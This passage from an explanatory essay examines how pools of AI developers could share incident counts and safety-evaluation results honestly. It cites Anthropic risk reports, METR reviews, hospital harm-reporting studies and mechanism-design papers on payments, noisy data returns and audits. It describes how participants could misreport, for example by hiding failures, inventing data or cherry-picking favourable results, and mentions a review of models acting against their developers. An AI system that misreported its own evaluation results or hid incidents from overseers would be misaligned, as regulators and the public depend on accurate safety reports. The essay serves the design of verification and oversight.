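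The public sentence may have been an honest summary, since Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

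A developer can get a result on the convenient side of a threshold without lying, by choosing favorable assumptions. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of about 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. If a pool asked for one number, a developer could choose from much of that range and defend its choice.

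Smaller distortions can be accidental. METR (2026) reviewed the previous risk report, from February, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this.

Anthropic withheld material openly when it redacted the November assessment, since METR was free to tell readers that evidence was missing. In a December 4 letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, repeated the company's explanation that the material could help rivals move faster. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions.

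Anthropic's reason is partly about safety, since a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast shouldn't want to help its rivals go faster. It also protects the company's lead. Other reviews offer some support for this reason. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. That review covered the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes, so it contained little that would help rivals speed up research. It was also based only on the internal risk report, which left less to redact. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company's redactions affected the conclusions except where METR says so.

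If information is too dangerous or valuable to publish, its owner can show it to somebody who will keep it secret. Anthropic did this with METR. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied to White the same day with a similar proposal, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic may reasonably worry that a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than METR. But each refusal of this kind makes it harder to believe that the danger of publication is the only reason for withholding the information.

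### Harm that nobody recorded

Many reports are missing for innocent reasons. The inspector general of the US health department had reviewers search patients' medical records for harm, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had captured it. The latest study, from July 2025, found 299 harmful events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them, compared with 86% in a 2012 report.

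In 46% of the patient harm events that hospitals missed, staff hadn't thought of the event as harm, which was the most common reason according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Staff may have seen the harm as an expected side effect of treatment. Pools with vague definitions of an incident will miss incidents for the same reason, even if all their members are honest.

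*Hospital 'harm events' slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds* (Early, 2025) reports that the law required hospitals to tell federal or state authorities about only 15 of 94 harm events they had captured, or 16%. If hospitals capture half of all harm and must report 16% of that, outsiders will hear about roughly 8%, even if every hospital obeys the law. A lawyer who advises a hospital or an AI developer to report only what the law requires is giving ordinary advice, but the result can look like concealment to outsiders.

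These explanations don't fit every case. *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's list of its studies, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare patient in hospital. Staff can hardly overlook such a fall or doubt that it was harmful. Medicare publishes each home's rate of serious falls to help families choose a home, so homes have a reason to leave some out, although careless paperwork could also explain part of the gap.

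AI developers also miss their own failures. The four cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed until the company searched its old transcripts, and its first search missed one of them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. If a pool had asked about such failures during those months, Anthropic could have answered "none" in good faith.

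Outsiders can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate omission by checking whether it makes the member look better, because every overlooked incident lowers the count. They need a second set of records. The inspector general could measure what hospitals had missed because federal inspectors could read patients' records. AI developers also keep detailed logs, but METR could read some of Anthropic's only because the company invited it to.

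## Can a pool be designed so that honest reporting pays?

Outsiders can rarely check a member's reports against a second set of records, so researchers have looked for rules under which members do best by reporting honestly. In the simplest case, all members want to measure the same quantity and have to pay for each measurement.

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) defines a member's total cost as its squared error plus what it spends on samples. An organization that collects *n* samples alone, each with a standard deviation of σ and a price of *c*, has a cost of σ²/*n* + *cn*. The cost is lowest when the organization collects σ/√*c* samples, which brings it to 2σ√*c*. If σ is 10 and *c* is 0.01, the organization collects 100 samples and its cost is 2.

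If *m* organizations share all their data, they do best by collecting σ/√(*cm*) samples each. Six organizations need about 41 each, or 245 altogether, and each one's cost drops to 0.82. If one of them collects nothing while the other five continue as before, it still receives their 204 samples, and its only cost is its squared error, 100/204, or 0.49. The cost to each of the other five rises to 0.90.

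Once the pool holds 100 samples, collecting another costs any of the six organizations more than the improvement to its own estimate is worth, so none of them adds more. Together they end up with no more data than one would have collected alone.

If the pool requires members to submit at least 41 samples to see the others' data, a member can invent 41 numbers, get the data and leave the fakes out of its own calculation. The other members can't leave them out because they don't know which numbers are fake. A cleverer cheat collects a few real samples and generates more that resemble them.

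### Returning noisier data to members that look different

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to compare each submission with the others' data and give worse data to members that look different. With six members, it works like this:

1. Each member submits about 41 samples.
2. To check Lab A, the operator takes the other five labs' 204 samples and picks 41 at random for comparison.
3. The operator calculates the difference between the average of Lab A's samples and the average of the comparison samples.
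4. It adds random noise to each of the remaining 163 samples. The noise has a standard deviation equal to that difference times a fixed number, about 17 in this example.
5. Lab A receives the 41 clean samples, the 163 noisy ones and the noise level. It combines them with its own, giving the noisy ones less weight.

A lab that collects too little data or makes numbers up will probably have an average further from the others' and so get noisier data back. According to the theorem, no member can do better than to collect the recommended amount and report it honestly, provided the others do the same. Every member also does at least as well as it would alone, and the members' combined cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

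The noise hurts honest members too. Two honest averages of 41 samples typically differ by about 2.2 through chance alone, which produces noise with a standard deviation of 38, nearly four times the natural spread of the data. Working through Chen and colleagues' formulas for six members gives these costs:

| Situation | Average cost per member |
|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 2.00 |
| Everyone shares honestly, with no check | 0.82 |
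| Everyone collects as little as suits it, with no check | 1.17 |
| Everyone shares honestly because of the check | 1.30 |

In a pool of six, the check adds more to the combined cost than the free-riding it prevents would, but it becomes worthwhile in larger pools. With 100 members, unchecked free-riding would raise the combined cost to about five times the minimum, while the check keeps it below twice the minimum. For pools of four or fewer, Chen and colleagues leave out the check and return everyone's data.

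The theorem also assumes that all members draw samples from the same normal distribution, that everyone knows σ and *c*, and that nobody has advance information about the answer. These assumptions could roughly hold for six developers that test the same freely available model, but not if each developer tests its own model.

In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024) study pools whose members pay different prices for their samples. Such a pool costs least to run when the members with the lowest prices collect most of the samples, but this can leave those members worse off than if they had stayed out. The paper offers a mechanism that avoids this problem, and proves that no efficient mechanism can make honesty a member's best choice regardless of what the others do. A member that suspects the others of lying may therefore have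 good reason to lie too.

### When members gain from a rival's mistakes

Members of Chen and colleagues' pool don't care how well the others do, but competitors might. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, give each member this payoff:

payoff = average squared error of the other members − λ × own squared error

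Each member sends the operator a number and gets back the average. The higher a member's λ, the more it cares about its own accuracy relative to its rivals' mistakes.

Suppose Lab A, one of six in a pool, adds 60 to the number it reports. The average rises by 10. Lab A can subtract the 10 and get the right answer, while its five rivals are off by 10. Adding 600 would mislead them more, and Lab A could correct for it just as easily. As long as anyone gives the pool's average some weight, a rival gains by distorting it more. Dorner and colleagues prove that the members therefore never settle on a limited amount of distortion, which makes the pool useless.

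A developer that reported 600 incidents when its peers had about six would attract attention, so the paper also covers lies of limited size. If each of six members can add random noise no larger than the ordinary variation among their numbers, the paper's formula gives a 71% reduction in a member's squared error from pooling, compared with 83% if everyone is honest. Rejecting entries outside a plausible range could therefore preserve much of the benefit.

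In Dorner and colleagues' first remedy, each member pays a constant, *C*, times the squared distance between its number and the average, and the operator divides each payment equally among the other members. Suppose Lab A randomly adds or subtracts 6. The average moves by 1, which raises its rivals' squared error by 1 on average. Lab A's number shifts by 5 relative to the average and every other number shifts by 1, so on average Lab A pays an extra 25*C* and receives an extra *C*. Lying leaves Lab A worse off if 24*C* is greater than 1. When all members are honest, their net payments average zero.

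This requires members to value money and accuracy on the same scale. If they don't, the operator can return a noisier average to members whose numbers look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues corrected this part of the paper after trying to formalize it in Lean, a proof-checking language, with a language model's help. They had overlooked that a member might ignore the pool's answer entirely. Noise can't hurt such a member, so the member can distort its number without limit. The corrected theorem assumes that every member gives the pool's answer at least a minimum weight. For six members with λ at 1, that minimum is about 87% if *C* is 0.05 and 14% if *C* is 1, but a higher *C* also means more noise for honest members.

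The experiments tested the payments on two small AI models, one that recognizes handwriting and one that classifies tweets by mood. The data came from thousands of writers, three of whom sent updates to the shared model at each step. A third of the writers added noise and earned more the worse the final model was. When the payments were high enough, these writers did best by adding almost no noise. Using the median of the updates instead of the average didn't remove the incentive to cheat, because cheats could do as much damage by adding more noise.

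Honest writers usually paid little. At the highest payment level in the handwriting test, 90% of them paid less than 0.006 over the whole run, while heavy noise worsened the model's error measure by 0.042. The figures for tweets were 0.034 and 0.079, so some honest writers paid a substantial amount there. All the cheating was simulated, so the experiments show that the payments made lying unprofitable, but not how companies would respond.

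### Agreement isn't the same as truth

These remedies are related to peer prediction, which rewards a report for how well it predicts other people's reports when nobody knows the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for online ratings. Dorner and colleagues cite a later proof that peer prediction draws out what participants all know instead of the truth, and a finding that human raters can settle on dishonest strategies even when honesty would also be stable. Six developers who all falsely report zero incidents could therefore be rewarded because their reports agree.

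Comparing averages can also fail on pass/fail results, which most safety evaluations produce. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that a member could look more honest by adding made-up results. Suppose developers know that failure rates are usually around 1%, and one of them sees three failures in 100 trials. It can add 200 invented passes to bring its rate down to 1%, which is probably closer to the others' average.

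One alternative uses a member's submitted data to make the best possible prediction about the other members' data, then scores that prediction. The operator already adjusts for what everyone knew beforehand, so a member gains nothing by making that adjustment itself. In one test, a member with 500 real sentences added 500 written by a small language model, and its average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Simpler comparisons also caught this fraud, but they lack the same guarantee. All of these methods assume that the members' data comes from one distribution.

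### Members that really are different

Six AI developers with different models will have different failure rates even if they all report honestly. Suppose the six labs with 2, 3, 4, 4, 8 and 19 incidents adopt Dorner and colleagues' payments with *C* at $10,000. The lab with 19 incidents is furthest from the average and pays about $1.42 million, while the other five all receive money. If it reports 8 incidents instead, it pays about $55,000, so payments meant to discourage lying give the lab a reason to lie.

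Dorner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that members can't tell in advance whether they will be outliers. They acknowledge that organizations with unusual data might stay out, and that a large enough group of colluding members could shift the average and reduce its own payments. A developer that expects to have the most incidents would have the most useful data, but it would also have good reason to stay out.

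Differences among members also give them another reason to lie, even if they wish each other well. If developers train a shared filter to detect dangerous requests, each wants it to work best on its own users' requests and so has a reason to exaggerate its contribution. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) calculates the effect for members that repeatedly update a shared estimate. By its formula, a member of a pool of six that doubles all its updates eventually cuts its own squared error by about 27%, while making the estimate less accurate for the others overall.

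*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging members for sending larger updates than the others. In simulations with three members, the charge removed the gain from exaggerating updates on handwriting and Shakespeare's text. On tweets, members gained little from exaggerating even without the charge. The method suits model training, but a pool that applied it to incident counts would charge the lab that reported the most incidents.

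Exaggeration can become extreme when members report opinions. Suppose six developers rate the danger of a new jailbreak from 0 to 10, and the average decides how urgently they all respond. Their honest ratings are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, which average 4, and each wants the average to match its own view. The developer at 7 reports 10 to raise the average, the one at 1 reports 0 to lower it, and the others exaggerate too, until the reports are three zeros and three tens, which average 5.

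*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if members want different results, all but at most one of them will exaggerate as far as the rules allow. Publishing the median is a well-known solution, because a developer whose rating is above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher rating. But it doesn't stop developers from misreporting failure rates if they all want the published figure to be low, because a developer whose rate is above the median can still lower the median by reporting a rate below it.

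### Checking numbers that nobody is allowed to see

All these checks compare individual submissions, which secure aggregation hides. The operator in Chen and colleagues' scheme sees everyone's raw samples and passes many of them to rivals. In Dorner and colleagues' scheme, the operator needs to know how far each number is from the average.

Members could run the comparison inside a secure multi-party computation, since the payments require only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are easy to compute for six numbers. But the payments would reveal a lot about the incident counts. If the average is 6.7 and a lab's squared distance from it is 152, the lab must have had 19 incidents, because the only other solution is negative. Redistributing the money obscures this a little, but one large bill would still identify the outlier, and anyone who saw all six payments and the total could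 probably work out the counts.

Noisy returns are easier to keep secret, because the computation can privately send each member its own version of the average. However, the pool then can't publish the true average, since the punished members could read it too. This would defeat one of the main purposes of a pool meant to inform regulators or the public.

Chen and colleagues also describe a version that returns only an estimate, without anyone's samples. If members must use the estimate as they receive it, the designer can bring the combined cost arbitrarily close to the minimum. But an organization can instead combine the estimate with its own data, which again lets it collect less data.

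Checking a reported number against the evidence behind it is more practical than comparing it with other members' numbers. This works even when members differ, so a lab with 19 incidents isn't penalized for being unusual.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a false report would earn a developer $10 million in business if nobody noticed. If an auditor catches the lie, the developer loses that business and pays a $40 million penalty. With a detection chance of *q*, lying earns 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* million dollars on average, or 10 − 50*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 20%. In general, lying loses money on average when the detection chance exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

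Suppose the developer ran 10,000 trials with nine failures and reported seven. An auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen logs has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two hidden failures. Reading about 1,060 logs raises the chance to 20%, which is enough to make the lie unprofitable. If the developer had hidden 20 failures, about 110 logs would give the same 20% chance, though a bigger lie would probably earn more. If the penalty were only $10 million, the auditor would need a 50% chance of detecting the smaller lie, which would require reading about 2,930 logs.

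The developer must not be able to change its logs after learning which ones the auditor wants. It can commit to them by publishing a hash of each day's logs, and it should also commit to the number it enters in the pool. The auditor can then confirm that this number matches the logs, and the other members don't have to see either.

Auditors can also concentrate on the members that report the highest scores. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a setting in which members report scores from 0 to 1 and want to look as good as possible. A member that reports a score *r* above a cutoff γ faces an audit with probability (*r* − γ)/(*r* + ξ), where ξ is the penalty for lying. A member that reports a score below γ receives γ as its score without an audit.

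With a cutoff of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, a member that claims 0.9 has a 21% chance of an audit, and one that claims 0.6 has a 6% chance. A liar that claims 0.9 gets 0.5 on average, which it could have got without lying. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce both the number of audits and the error in the scores if honesty must always be a best choice, honest members must never lose and the penalty must be limited.

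With this cutoff, the pool would overstate the safety of its worst members. A developer with a true score of 0.2, for example, would receive 0.5. Lowering the cutoff to zero fixes this but raises the audit chance for a claim of 0.9 to 47%.

The rule also assumes that an audit finds the exact score. If an auditor repeats a test instead of reading the logs, it might find 13 failures where an honest developer reported 10. Meir and colleagues offer versions of the rule for such noisy audits. These use proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give a member the best expected result for reporting its true average. They are less efficient, so it makes more sense to read the original logs where they exist.

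### Other ways to keep members honest

For safety evaluations, a secure enclave that counts the failures itself can make many of these audits unnecessary, but the pool still has to check which model the enclave tested and whether the developer withheld other results. Enclaves are less useful for incidents, because incidents happen in ordinary use and a person often has to recognize them.

Making access depend on contribution discourages members from sending nothing. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes a scheme that gives better models to members that provide more data. But rewarding quantity without checking quality encourages members to make up data, as Chen and colleagues' example of 41 invented samples shows.

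Promises of future contributions also need enforcement. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) finds that members honestly report how willing they are to collect data if the mechanism holds them to the amounts that result from their reports. Without enforcement, a member can understate its willingness so that the others collect more, then collect more than it announced and benefit from both the others' extra data and its own.

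If a safety pool withholds an urgent jailbreak warning from a free-riding developer, that developer's users may be harmed. It would be better to send warnings to everyone and reserve peer comparisons, detailed analyses and votes on the pool's rules for members that contribute.

Legal duties can provide the large penalty that makes occasional audits effective. A voluntary pool can expel a member, but expulsion is a weak penalty if the member wanted to leave anyway, while a regulator can fine a developer whether or not it belongs to a pool. The law also has to give somebody the power to inspect logs, because even a large fine is a weak deterrent when there is almost no chance of detecting a false report.

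Outsiders can check some claims without access to a developer's records. The developer that reports only the luckiest of its 27 results claims four failures in 1,000 trials, when the true rate is 1%. An outsider might run 1,000 comparable trials through the developer's public service and find ten failures. If the true rate were 0.4%, ten or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time, so the outsider would have good reason to question the reported result. This check works only for models that outsiders can use, and only with the public safeguards switched on. A developer might also recognize the tester's account and treat it differently.

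None of these remedies reveals an incident that was never recorded. An auditor with raw logs may find an incident that the developer overlooked, as Anthropic did when it searched its old transcripts. But if a developer switched off logging, deleted the transcripts before committing to them or never monitored a tool, its report of zero incidents will match its records. So a pool also needs rules on what members must log and how long they must keep it.
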